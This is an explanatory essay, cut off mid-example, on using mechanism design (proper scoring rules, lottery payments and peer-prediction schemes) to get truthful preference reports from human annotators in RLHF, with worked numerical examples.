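# How to get truthful preference reports from annotators who have interests of their own

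## How annotators' reports become a model, and what truthful reporting means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains machine learning systems on people's judgements of their outputs. An annotator reads two answers from a language model to the same question and marks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these judgements and adjust the model to produce more of what annotators preferred. The method suits qualities, such as tact, that people recognise easily but programmers cannot write down as a rule. It also makes the finished system depend on what annotators chose to report, and some may have had reasons to misreport what they thought. Mechanism design, a branch of economic theory, studies rules under which people who pursue their own interests still reveal what they know. In the last few years, researchers have begun to apply it to RLHF.

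Papers call the people who do the judging annotators, labelers, raters or agents. An annotator's report is what she submits, which may be a choice, a ranking or a probability.

RLHF is now only one part of what developers do to a language model after its initial training on text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three parts: teaching the model by example to follow instructions, tuning it to people's preferences (which includes RLHF), and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can verify. Human reports therefore matter most where no program can check the answer, which is also where a false report is hardest to catch.

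### From one comparison to a trained model

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a student asks a chatbot how to respond to a professor's email about a late assignment and gets two answers. The polite answer suggests an apology, an explanation and a new deadline. The blunt answer suggests telling the professor only that the student was busy.

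Suppose (the numbers from here on are only an illustration) that a developer shows the pair to a hundred annotators, asks each of them which answer most users would prefer, and gets eighty votes for the polite one. The developer now wants a reward model, which is a function, in practice a neural network, that gives any answer a score. The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model. Under it, the chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards, r(A) and r(B):

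P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being picked. A reward gap of 1 raises the better answer's chance to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%. One way to derive the formula is to assume that each annotator perceives each answer's reward plus a random error, drawn from the bell-like Gumbel distribution, and picks the answer that seems better. Under this model, some annotators in a crowd will therefore pick the worse answer even if all of them are identical and perfectly honest.

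To fit the reward model, the developer finds the scores that make the observed choices most likely, which are also the scores that minimise the average of −log P over those choices. For the 80–20 split, a gap of 0 gives an average loss of 0.69 and a gap of 3 gives 0.65. The loss is lowest, at 0.50, when the gap is ln(80/20), or about 1.39. Adding ten points to both scores would change nothing, because the loss depends only on the gap.

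The developer then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model, raising the average score of its answers minus a penalty for drifting away from the model as it stood before. The penalty is a constant β times a measure of distance between the two models (the Kullback-Leibler divergence). It is included because a reward model becomes unreliable on text unlike the text that people compared. Zeng and colleagues give the ideal result in closed form, in which each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the old model gave our two answers equally often and never gave any other, and β is 0.5, the new model gives the polite answer 94% of the time, although only 80% of annotators preferred it. A smaller β would raise that percentage further.

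Suppose ten of the eighty annotators mark the blunt answer instead because they would like chatbots to be blunter, though they still believe that most users would prefer the polite one. The split becomes 70–30, the fitted gap falls to 0.85, and the blunt answer's share of the model's output rises from about 6% to about 16%. In a real system the effect would extend beyond this one email, because the reward model also scores answers that nobody has compared.

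One shortcut, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and fits the language model directly to the comparisons. It still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption, and nothing changes for the annotator.

The number of people involved can be small. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early language model trained this way at OpenAI. The reward model learned from rankings of outputs on some 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment to the *stated* preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves. The training procedure has access only to the preferences people state.

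### What an annotator gets out of a report

An annotator's interest in what she reports has three parts:

utility = payment − cost of effort + stake in the model

An annotator's stake is whatever she gains or loses from how the trained model behaves, apart from any pay. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives each annotator her own reward function and defines her stake as the average reward, by that function, of what the trained model does across the situations it will meet. This definition leaves out payment and effort. Theorists who study payments usually add money to the value of the outcome and call the resulting utility quasi-linear. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) adds money in this way in its review of machine-learned auctions and voting rules. The quasi-linear form assumes that a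 dollar is worth the same to the annotator whatever the model turns out to be like, which is a mild simplification for sums of this size.

Each term produces its own kind of bad report.

*Careless* reports occur because comparing two long answers takes time and effort. If the pay is a flat rate per comparison and the annotator doesn't care about the model, her best policy is to click at random. Random clicks shrink the measured gap between the answers without favoring either one. If half of our hundred annotators clicked at random, the expected split would be 65–35 instead of 80–20 and the fitted gap would shrink to 0.62, but the polite answer would still score higher.

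*Conforming* reports arise when an annotator's pay or prospect of more work depends on agreeing with somebody, so she reports what she expects that party to say. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's team, when choosing annotators for InstructGPT, compared candidates' labels with its own and used 75% agreement as a soft cut-off. A candidate who knows of such a rule has good reason to learn the researchers' preferences and report those instead of her own. Conforming reports look like good ones because agreement is high, but they contain little that the buyer didn't already know.

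*Steering* reports come from annotators who have a stake in how the model behaves. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider labelers who misreport to amplify a bias or promote a narrative they favour, and the ten annotators in the email example were doing something similar. Steering reports push the model in a particular direction, so they need not average out as more people join. Paying for effort doesn't help either, because an annotator who wants to influence the model already has good reason to read carefully.

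Rawat (2026) lists inattentive, strategic and ideologically motivated labelers together in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, and one person can be all three at once. But a remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. A bonus for matching the majority gives careless annotators a reason to read, and also gives thoughtful annotators with unusual views a reason to hide them.

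Bad reports are also hard to spot by looking at them. In the work behind *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to text, the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time when choosing the best of four outputs, even though they had designed the task. Random guessing would give 25%, so their choices clearly had some shared basis. Still, with this much disagreement, a report that differs from the majority is very weak evidence of carelessness, and even weaker evidence of lying.

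### A belief about a fact, or a preference of her own

Whether a report is truthful depends on what the buyer asked for, and buyers ask for two quite different things.

Some questions ask for a belief, such as "Which answer is correct?" or "Which answer will most users prefer?" The second is about tastes, but they are other people's tastes, so a survey could settle it. Other questions ask for the annotator's own preference, such as which answer she likes better or how she thinks the system should behave. No survey or later event can show that her preference is wrong.

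Coyne makes a related division by asking what annotators are for. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, in which case a fitting question is "Which best fits company policy?" They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority of their own to decide how the system behaves, as a representative sample of the people it will affect. The first two roles call for the annotator's beliefs about the designers, the world or the community, while the third calls for her own view. Coyne notes that these roles can overlap. A buyer can learn what a community wants by polling a representative sample of it, and then each annotator reports her own preference while the buyer treats the whole collection as evidence.

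This changes what counts as a bad report. Coyne quotes OpenAI's researchers saying more or less that they wanted contractors to reproduce the researchers' own judgement. If so, an annotator who guesses at their taste is doing her job, but the same guess spoils the data when the buyer wants to know what she herself thinks. It also changes which checks are available. A common one is the gold question, an item whose answer the buyer already knows, mixed in with the real ones. Gold questions make sense for beliefs, but when used on annotators' own preferences they mostly penalise honest people with minority tastes.

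Buyers often don't say which they want. Coyne's example is the InstructGPT instruction to make sure outputs are helpful, truthful and harmless, which leaves an annotator free to apply company policy, community standards or her own idea of harm. When the question is that loose, "truthful reporting" has no definite meaning, and it's hard to see how a payment could reward it.

The reasons to lie differ as well. An annotator with a stake may simply name the wrong answer when asked what most users prefer, as the ten did. When asked which of just these two answers she herself prefers, she has no reason to name the one she likes less, but she can exaggerate her preference. Kleine Buening and colleagues count an annotator as truthful if her choices follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities for her real rewards, and as misreporting if they follow the probabilities for some other rewards. Someone whose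 real rewards for two answers differ by 1 would pick her favourite in 73% of many similar comparisons. If she picks it every time, the fitted gap grows and the model moves further toward her preference. No single choice can be detected as a lie, because she misreports only through how often she picks each answer.

### Mechanisms and incentive compatibility

A mechanism is the announced set of rules for turning reports into payments and a trained model. An and Du, like many others, describe mechanism design as "inverse game theory", because the designer starts from the outcome she wants and looks for rules under which self-interested people will bring it about, rather than starting from the rules and working out what people will do.

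A mechanism is *incentive-compatible* if truthful reporting is each annotator's best choice. The strong version of this makes no assumption about what anyone else does. For every annotator, every possible lie and every set of reports the others might submit,

utility(truth, others' reports) ≥ utility(lie, others' reports)

Economists call a mechanism *strategyproof* if truth is a dominant strategy, meaning that no one can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. A majority vote on which of two models to release is strategyproof for voters who care only about the outcome, because voting against your favourite can never help it win. Averaging is not strategyproof. Suppose annotators say on a scale from 0 to 10 how blunt the chatbot should be, and the developer trains it to the average. Someone who wants a 6 and expects the others to average 4 should say 10 to pull the result towards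 6.

The weaker, equilibrium version requires only that truth be an annotator's best choice when the others are truthful too. Suppose a scheme pays two annotators whenever they agree, and each one's honest opinion is her best guess at the other's. An annotator then does best to be honest if her partner is honest, but if her partner always clicks on the left-hand answer, she does best to click left as well. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on how confident she is that strangers will be truthful.

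A mechanism that is not strategyproof can still be close to it. An and Du define an annotator's *regret* as the most she could gain by misreporting instead of telling the truth. A mechanism is *approximately strategyproof* if this gain never exceeds some small stated amount ε, whatever the others report. In the email example, suppose an annotator would pay $100 to have the chatbot always give the blunt answer instead of always the polite one. With the votes at 80–20, switching her one vote to the blunt answer raises its share by about 0.7 percentage points, which is worth about 70 cents to her. A switched vote has the most effect when the votes are nearly even, where it raises the share by about two points. So for her, with one vote among a hundred, the ordinary training rule is strategyproof to within about $2. With one vote among a thousand, the figure would be about 20 cents, but a person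 who labels hundreds of pairs has far more to gain.

The *revelation principle* is a theorem that any outcome a mechanism reaches when people play their best strategies can also be reached by a mechanism in which they report their preferences truthfully. In the second mechanism, each person states her real preferences, and the rules carry out the strategy she would have chosen in the first. We can therefore consider only truthful mechanisms, because if none of them can achieve a result, no other mechanism can.

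The principle doesn't tell anyone which mechanism to use. For annotators, there are five positions:

- Pay for accuracy: where the answer will eventually become known, pay each annotator according to how close her report came to it.
- Pay for agreement: where no answer will ever become known, pay her according to how her report compares with those of other annotators.
- Charge for influence: make her pay for the loss that her report, by changing the model, imposes on everybody else.
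- Limit influence without money: change the training rule so that a false report gains little, as Kleine Buening and colleagues propose on the ground that payments are often impractical.
- Treat bad labels as a matter of quality control: test annotators and mix in gold questions or, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes for anonymous users whom nobody can test, give less weight to data that looks unreliable.

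## Paying for accuracy against a known outcome

Suppose that next month the chatbot will show one randomly chosen user both replies to the professor's email and record which one he chooses. Today the developer asks an annotator for the probability that this user will choose the polite reply. She reports a number r between 0 and 1, and after the user chooses, the developer pays her an amount that depends on r and on his choice.

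A *scoring rule* is a formula that turns a stated probability and a later outcome into a payment. It is *proper* if an annotator maximizes her expected payment by reporting what she believes, and *strictly proper* if every other report would lower her expected payment.

The most obvious rule, which *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) discusses, pays a forecaster the probability she gave to whatever happened. This rule isn't proper. Suppose the developer pays $10 times that probability, and the annotator believes there is a 60% chance that the user will choose the polite reply. If she reports 0.6, she has a 60% chance of $6 and a 40% chance of $4, which averages $5.20. If she reports 1, she has a 60% chance of $10 and a 40% chance of nothing, which averages $6. She therefore earns more on average by claiming certainty she doesn't have. Any annotator who thinks the polite reply is more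 likely than not has the same reason to report 1, so the developer can't tell a hunch from near-certainty.

### The quadratic and logarithmic rules

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to find a scoring rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game. Brier was writing about weather forecasts. His quadratic rule, which people also call the Brier score, penalises the square of the error. As a payment it is

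pay = a × (1 − (x − r)²)

where x is 1 if the user chooses the polite reply and 0 if he doesn't, and a, the payment scale, is the most the annotator can earn. If she believes that the probability is p, her expected pay is

a × (1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r²)

Multiplying this out and collecting the terms gives

a × (1 − p(1 − p)) − a × (r − p)²

The first part doesn't depend on her report r. The second part is zero if she reports p and negative otherwise, so a false report costs her a(r − p)² on average.

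Here is what an annotator with p = 0.6 can expect to earn from four reports when a is $10. The last column uses the linear rule from above.

| Report | Quadratic pay if he chooses polite | Quadratic pay if he chooses blunt | Expected pay, quadratic | Expected pay, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 | $5.00 |
| 0.6 | $8.40 | $6.40 | $7.60 | $5.20 |
| 0.9 | $9.90 | $1.90 | $6.70 | $5.80 |
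| 1 | $10.00 | $0.00 | $6.00 | $6.00 |

Her loss grows with the square of the amount by which she shades her report, so small lies cost her little. Shading the report by 0.1 costs her 10 cents, while shading it by 0.3 costs 90 cents.

The logarithmic rule pays a × ln(q) plus a constant, where q is the probability the annotator gave to what actually happened. It is also strictly proper, and the expected cost of a lie is a times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between her belief and her report. An annotator who believes 0.6 and reports 0.9 expects to lose about 0.31a. The penalty is unbounded, since someone who reports 0 for an event that then happens owes an infinite amount. A developer who pays real money would therefore have to forbid reports very close to 0 or 1. A developer who fits a reward model by minimising the average of −log P is already using the logarithmic rule to score the model's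 predicted choices.

A buyer of labels has strong reasons to use a proper rule. The developer doesn't need to know what the annotator believes. The annotator's pay depends only on her own report and the outcome, so telling the truth is a dominant strategy and she has no reason to wonder whether the other annotators are honest. She also reveals how confident she is, which she can't do with a single click. In the email example, the developer needed a hundred votes to learn that the split was 80–20 and that the fitted reward gap should be 1.39. One well-informed annotator who reports 0.8 supplies the same figure, since ln(0.8/0.2) is 1.39. Proper rules also have a long record outside machine learning. Waghmare and Ziegel mention that the public forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus evaluate their participants with the Brier and logarithmic scores, respectively.

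### The convex curve behind every proper rule

There are infinitely many proper rules, and one theorem describes them all. John McCarthy, better known for designing the programming language Lisp, characterised them in 1956 for events with finitely many outcomes, and Leonard Savage developed the idea in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, gave a rigorous version that also covers forecasts of continuous quantities. For a yes-or-no event, and setting aside some technicalities about infinite payments, a rule is proper exactly when it has the form

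pay if the event happens = G(r) + (1 − r) × G′(r)

pay if it doesn't = G(r) − r × G′(r)

for some convex function G, meaning a curve that never bends downward, with slope G′. The rule is strictly proper when G is strictly convex, so that the curve has no straight stretches.

The reason is easiest to see on a graph with the annotator's belief on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and her expected pay on the vertical axis. Each report fixes two payments, one for each reply the user might pick. Under the $10 quadratic rule, reporting 0.9 pays $1.90 if the user picks the blunt reply and $9.90 if he picks the polite one, so her expected pay is a straight line that rises from $1.90 at belief 0 to $9.90 at belief 1. Every other report has its own line. An annotator with belief 0.6 picks the report whose line is highest at 0.6.

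Under a proper rule, the highest line at each belief is the line for reporting that belief, so the highest lines together trace out G, the expected pay of an honest annotator. G is convex because the highest of a collection of straight lines can only bend upward. Each line touches G at the belief it belongs to and never rises above G, so it is a tangent. Conversely, any convex curve gives a proper rule if the two payments for each report are the heights of the two ends of the tangent at that report, because a tangent to a convex curve never rises above it.

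The cost of a lie is the vertical gap, at the annotator's true belief, between the curve and the tangent for the false report. For the $10 quadratic rule, the curve is a shallow bowl, $10 high at both ends and $7.50 in the middle. At belief 0.6 its height is $7.60, and the tangent for a report of 0.9 is 90 cents lower. The linear rule fails because its lines all cross at belief 0.5 and $5. Above 0.5, the highest line is always the steepest one, which is the line for a report of 1.

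A curve with straight segments gives a rule that is proper but not strictly proper, since all reports along one segment share a tangent and earn the same payment for a given outcome. In the extreme case, the curve is a V, and the rule pays a fixed prize if the answer the annotator called more likely is right and nothing otherwise. Paying annotators a bonus for each correct choice between two answers is an example of this rule. It gives an annotator a reason to name the answer she thinks more likely, but her choice doesn't show whether she is certain or only has a hunch.

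### What the rules require

The proof assumes several things that a developer would have to arrange. The most basic are that somebody will observe the outcome and that the annotator trusts the developer to check it and pay her accordingly. She will forecast whatever the developer checks. If one item in ten has the wrong answer in the key, an annotator who is certain of the right answer should report 0.9, because the developer pays her against the key. A developer who knows the error rate can correct for this, but one who doesn't will think she is less sure of the right answer than she is.

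Her report also must not change the outcome. McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) observes that most later work makes it without saying so. Suppose the chatbot displays the polite reply more prominently the higher the annotator's forecast, and users partly follow the display. If she reports 0.6, the real chance is 0.6, and each point she adds to her report raises the real chance by 0.4 points. Only a forecast of 0.6 matches the real chance, but under the quadratic rule her best report is 0.8. The real chance then becomes 0.68, so she is off by twelve points, but she expects $7.68 instead of $7.60 because a 68–32 event is easier to predict than a 60–40 one.

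Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that for every strictly proper rule, not only the quadratic one, there are situations in which the only self-consistent forecast is not the best-paid one. Under fairly mild assumptions, the two almost never coincide. In their simulations with the quadratic rule, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. For yes-or-no events, they design rules that bring the best-paid report as close as they like to a self-consistent one, provided the forecaster's influence is limited. They prove that no rule can do this when there are three or more possible outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper rules can reward a forecaster for manipulating the event, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids the problem in his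 model.

A related problem arises when the reports determine which outcome is observed. Suppose the annotator forecasts how likely each reply is to satisfy the student, and the developer sends only the more promising one and scores only that forecast. She believes the polite reply has a 60% chance and the blunt one 10%. If she says so, the student gets the polite reply and she expects $7.60. If she reports 5% for the polite reply instead, the student gets the blunt one and she expects $9.10, because her 10% forecast is accurate and an outcome with a 10% chance is easier to predict than one with a 60% chance. The payment alone gives her a reason to lie, since she doesn't care which reply the student gets.

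*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) traces the general impossibility result for this situation to Othman and Sandholm in 2010 and proposes avoiding it by making several forecasters compete. It also cites an older solution, choosing at random with every option given some chance. For annotation, this would mean sometimes showing users the reply that the annotators liked less, and paying more for forecasts about replies that users seldom see, because those forecasts rarely count.

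The payment also has to cover the effort of reading. A proper rule makes an annotator report what she believes, but she may not have much of a belief until she has read both answers. Suppose she would put the chances at 50–50 before reading, careful reading would move her to 80–20 one way or the other, and the two minutes it takes are worth 50 cents to her. Under the quadratic rule, reading raises her expected pay from 0.75a to 0.84a. To make that gain of 0.09a worth her time, the payment scale a has to be at least $5.56 for this item. Below that, she is better off skipping the reading and honestly reporting 0.5.

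In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) identify the proper scoring rule that gives an annotator the strongest incentive to make the effort when the payment for each item must stay between zero and a fixed maximum. Under this rule, her expected payment plotted against her belief is V-shaped, with the tip at the belief she would hold without reading. In the example, the rule pays a fixed prize, a, for a correct choice. Reading raises her chance of winning from 50% to 80%, which adds 0.3a to her expected payment, so a prize of $1.67 is enough to make reading worthwhile.

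It matters how confident an annotator must be in the first answer before picking it earns her more, on average, than picking the second. If the first answer is better in 80% of items, a flat prize for correct choices gives a lazy annotator who always picks the first answer 80% of the money. One rule that sets the threshold at 80% pays $1 for correctly picking the second answer and 25 cents for correctly picking the first. Someone who doesn't read then expects 20 cents per item whichever she picks.

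The V-shaped rule motivates effort, but the developer learns only which side of the tip the annotator's belief falls on. Mixing in a small amount of a strictly proper rule formally restores the incentive to state the exact number. The quadratic rule can be very far from optimal when the developer knows what the annotator believes about an item before reading it, but it does better when the developer knows less. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) shows that the quadratic and logarithmic rules can each be optimal when the developer is unsure what annotators would learn from their effort.

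Li and colleagues also warn that when a form has many criteria, scoring the annotator on each one separately and adding up the scores can leave her almost no reason to work, because careful reading may reveal something about only one criterion in each answer. They find that it can be far better to let her choose, after reading, the one criterion on which she is scored.

Finally, the annotator must have no interest in what she reports beyond the score it earns. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, points out that the standard theory assumes this, and an annotator with a stake in the model violates the assumption. The developer can also create such an interest by accident. If it dismisses everyone whose average score falls below some line, an annotator who is just under the line with a few items left does better to gamble on extreme reports. Adjusting the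 scores can also give annotators a reason to misreport. For example, weather forecasters often restate a score as an improvement over some reference forecast, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that the resulting "skill scores" are generally improper even when the original score was proper. For the Brier score, the gain from exploiting this becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

### Risk aversion and payment in lottery tickets

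So far the annotator has cared only about her average pay. Most people also dislike risk, and under the quadratic rule honesty is often the riskier choice. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who faces a quadratic rule with a scale of 100 and believes that a project has a 75% chance of success. If he reports 75%, he gets 93.75 when the project succeeds and 43.75 when it fails, or 81.25 on average. If he reports 50%, he gets 75 either way, which a sufficiently cautious analyst prefers.

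A less cautious person would shift the report only part of the way. Someone with no other money, whose satisfaction grew with the logarithm of the payment, would report about 0.66 in the analyst's place. The distortion may be smaller for annotators, because they face little overall risk when the developer scores them on hundreds of items for small sums. It would be larger if the developer scored only a few items and paid a lot for each.

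A developer could adjust the payments to cancel the effect of an annotator's attitude to risk if it knew that attitude exactly, but it won't. Liu and Saona look for rules that are proper at every level of risk aversion in the family they study. Apart from rules whose payments don't depend on the report, and some leeway for reports of complete certainty, they find only the two-line rules described earlier, which pay one fixed amount if the outcome she called more likely occurs and a smaller fixed amount otherwise. Ordinary payments that work for everybody can therefore reveal which answer she thinks more likely, but not her exact probability.

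Paying the annotator in chances to win a prize, instead of in dollars, avoids this problem. *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009) gives a general version. The annotator reports r. After the user has chosen, the developer calculates her squared error, (x − r)², and draws a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If her squared error is smaller than the random number, she wins a fixed prize. Otherwise she gets nothing (or a smaller prize).

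Her chance of winning is 1 minus her squared error, so the quadratic rule now determines her odds. With a belief of 0.6, an honest report wins 76% of the time and a report of 0.9 wins 67% of the time. Every report leads to a bet between the same two amounts, so anyone who prefers the prize to nothing wants the better odds, however much she dislikes risk. The proof doesn't depend on her wealth or the shape of her utility function, and Hossain and Okui show that the rule also works for some people who don't maximise expected utility at all. But she must still handle probabilities consistently, and laboratory tests of payment by lottery have given conflicting results.

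Paying by lottery only removes the distortion caused by the annotator's attitude to risk. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) notes that a binarised rule still needs the prize to be worth the same to her whichever outcome occurs, and Hossain and Okui state that their rule fails when she has a personal stake in the event.

### What could serve as the outcome in annotation

A weather forecast can be checked against the next day's weather, but an annotator's comparison of two language model answers usually has no such outcome to check it against, so the developer has to produce one.

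*Gold questions*, the hidden items with known answers, are the cheapest way to pay for accuracy. The developer scores annotators only on these items, but annotators can't tell which they are, so they have to treat every item as if it might count. If one item in ten is gold, a scale of $10 on the gold items has the same effect on average as a scale of $1 on every item. To make two minutes of reading worthwhile, the developer would need about $56 on each gold item under the quadratic rule, or about $17 under the V-shaped rule.

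A gold question checks the annotator's belief about what the answer key contains. This works well for questions such as whether a calculation is correct. But the items for which a developer has a reliable key tend to be clear-cut, and if annotators learn to recognise them, they no longer have this incentive on the other items.

An *expert panel's verdict* lets the developer score real items. Li and colleagues describe a version for university courses, in which students review one another's work and forecast the marks that the teaching staff will give. A developer could ask annotators to forecast the verdict of its own researchers, then have the researchers judge a random sample of the items. This again checks the annotators' beliefs, this time about the panel. It suits a developer who wants annotators to apply its own judgement to more items, but it is a poor way to learn anything the panel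 doesn't already think. The verdicts will also be noisy. The OpenAI researchers who often disagreed about the best of four outputs would have been hard to forecast, and honest annotators would seldom have reported much confidence.

*A later user's choice*, the outcome this section began with, checks an annotator's belief about other people's preferences. The developer needs only one user's choice per item, not a poll. An annotator who believes that 80% of users would choose the polite reply still does best to report 0.8. Developers of chatbots with many users could collect such choices easily. But the user's click is itself a preference report that nobody has paid him to make carefully, so he may click at random or try to steer the model. His choice also doesn't show which answer is correct. If users tend to prefer confident mistakes, annotators who forecast well will predict that preference.

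In a *delayed audit*, the developer picks a small random sample of items and spends heavily on checking each one, for instance by running the code for a week or having a specialist trace every citation. The audit checks a belief about a fact, and it can cover hard questions that have no ready-made answer key. The payment has to grow as audits become rarer, so if the developer audits one item in fifty, the payment on each audited item must be fifty times what it would be if every item were audited. The annotator then faces a small chance of a large payment, possibly months away. Paying her in lottery tickets would deal with her dislike of the risk, but she would still have to believe that the developer will be around to pay.

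None of these outcomes can be used to check an annotator's report of her own taste. They show what is correct or what other people like, so paying her to match them would reward her for reporting that instead of what she prefers.

Only the annotator's own behaviour could count as evidence of her preference, and she controls it. Suppose the developer asks how likely she is to pick the blunt reply when she sees the same pair again next week, then scores her forecast against her choice. She can report a probability of 1, pick the blunt reply and collect the full $10, whatever she really likes. An annotator who is truly torn between the two replies, and says so, expects only $7.50. Because she determines the outcome she is forecasting, the rule rewards consistency rather than honesty.

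A developer can give an annotator a reason to choose according to her taste by making her the only user of whichever chatbot she picks. But this works only because she has a stake in the outcome, which a scoring rule has to rule out, and a developer who trains one model for everybody can't make each annotator that offer.

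## Paying for agreement with other annotators when no answer is known

No later event can show whether an annotator really prefers a blunt reply to a polite one. But other people have read the same two replies, and because tastes overlap, her preference is some evidence about theirs. In *peer prediction*, the developer uses this overlap by basing each annotator's payment on other annotators' reports instead of on a known answer.

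The simplest form, *output agreement*, pays two annotators a fixed sum whenever their answers match. Suppose the developer asks a hundred annotators which reply they prefer. Each thinks the share of people who prefer the polite reply is equally likely to be 90% or 60%, so before considering her own preference, she would put the chance that a random peer prefers the polite reply at 75%. If she prefers the blunt reply, she revises that estimate. Her preference is four times as common in the 60% case as in the 90% case, so she now gives the 60% case a probability of 0.8 and puts the chance that a random peer prefers the polite reply at 66%. The same calculation gives 78% for an annotator who prefers the polite reply.

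Suppose a match pays $1 and everybody else is honest. The annotator who prefers the blunt reply earns 34 cents on average if she says so and 66 cents if she says "polite", so she hides her view. Once everyone who shares it does the same, all hundred say "polite" and collect the full dollar, and the developer learns nothing. According to *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025), output agreement requires each annotator to think that her honest answer, whatever it is, is also her peer's most likely answer. An annotator who knows she is in the minority doesn't meet this condition, because she expects her peer to disagree with her.

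### Correcting for how common an answer is

Her preference for the blunt reply is, however, some evidence of what a peer prefers. It raises her estimate of the chance that a peer prefers the blunt reply from 25% to 34%. "Blunt" is still the less likely answer, but it is more likely than if she preferred the polite reply. Economists have found several ways to base payment on that increase rather than on agreement alone.

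Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published one of them in 2005. Under their method, the developer turns each report into a forecast of a peer's report and pays for the forecast with a proper scoring rule. If she says "blunt", the developer enters a 66% chance that the peer says "polite", and if she says "polite", it enters 78%. She believes the chance is 66%, so the honest report, "blunt", gets her the better forecast. With the $10 quadratic rule, she expects $7.76 for the truth and $7.61 for the lie. But the developer has to know the odds that annotators start from and what each taste implies about the others, and knowing that much might make asking unnecessary. The annotators also have to share those starting odds.

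Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, from 2004, works without this knowledge because the annotators supply it. Each of them gives her own answer and also forecasts what share of the others will give each answer. A proper scoring rule pays for the forecast. For the answer itself, she scores

ln(actual share giving that answer / average forecast of that share)

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer therefore scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. The annotator who prefers the blunt reply expects 34% of the others to agree with her, while people who prefer the polite reply forecast only 22%. The average forecast lies between the two, so she expects "blunt" to beat it. Working through both cases, she expects a score of 0.17 for "blunt" and −0.12 for "polite".

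Prelec's proof requires a very large number of annotators who start from the same beliefs, so that two people with the same taste make the same forecast. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, credit the truth serum as the first scheme in which honesty is an equilibrium, or stable pattern of behaviour, and no other equilibrium pays annotators more. They also point out that it demands complicated reports. Annotators must forecast everyone else's choices as well as give their own, which takes longer than simply clicking an answer.

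Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh's 2013 rule needs only the annotators' answers, because it estimates how common an answer is from other items. An annotator earns $1 if her answer matches a peer's answer on the same item and loses $1 if it matches that peer's answer on a different item. Suppose every item in a batch pairs a polite reply with a blunt one, each for a new email, and the odds are the same for every item. An annotator who prefers the blunt reply expects her peer to say "blunt" 34% of the time on the same item and 25% of the time on a different one. She therefore expects to gain 34 − 25 = 9 cents by saying "blunt" and to lose 75 − 66 = 9 cents by saying "polite".

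This table compares the four schemes for an annotator who prefers the blunt reply. The last column shows what each person earns if everyone always says "polite" and, under the truth serum, also forecasts that everyone will.

| Scheme | Says "blunt" (true) | Says "polite" (false) | Everyone always says "polite" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement, $1 | $0.34 | $0.66 | $1.00 |
| Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, $10 quadratic | $7.76 | $7.61 | $9.52 |
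| Bayesian truth serum, score for the answer | 0.17 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh, $1 | $0.09 | −$0.09 | $0 |

Under Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's method, honest reporting is an equilibrium, but so is everyone giving the same answer, which pays more because the answers are then very easy to predict. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays two annotators for matching on the same item and deducts for matching on different items, so annotators who all give one fixed answer to every item earn nothing.

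This method assumes that the items are statistically alike and independent of one another. Chen and colleagues observe that comparisons violate this assumption. Someone who prefers the first answer to the second and the second to the third will probably prefer the first to the third, so her reports on the three pairs are not independent.

### A bonus and a penalty for comparisons

Chen, Feng and Yu turn the connection to use. Add a third reply, which makes a joke about the late assignment. Anna compares the polite reply with the blunt one, Ben compares the joking reply with the blunt one, and Cara compares the joking reply with the polite one. Write each report as +1 if the annotator prefers the reply named first here and −1 if she or he prefers the other. Anna's payment is

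pay = Anna × Ben − Anna × Cara

She earns a bonus if she agrees with Ben and pays a penalty if she agrees with Cara. In general, if an annotator compares a with a′, the developer picks any third item a″, then picks one peer who compared a″ with a′ and another who compared a″ with a.

If Anna prefers the polite reply to the blunt one, the polite reply is probably good and the blunt one probably bad. Ben will therefore probably prefer the joke to the blunt reply, which agrees with Anna's +1, and Cara will probably prefer the polite reply to the joke, which disagrees with it.

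Suppose all six orders of quality are equally likely beforehand, each annotator independently picks the better reply in any pair 80% of the time, and each point is worth a dollar. Anna reads the replies and prefers the polite one.

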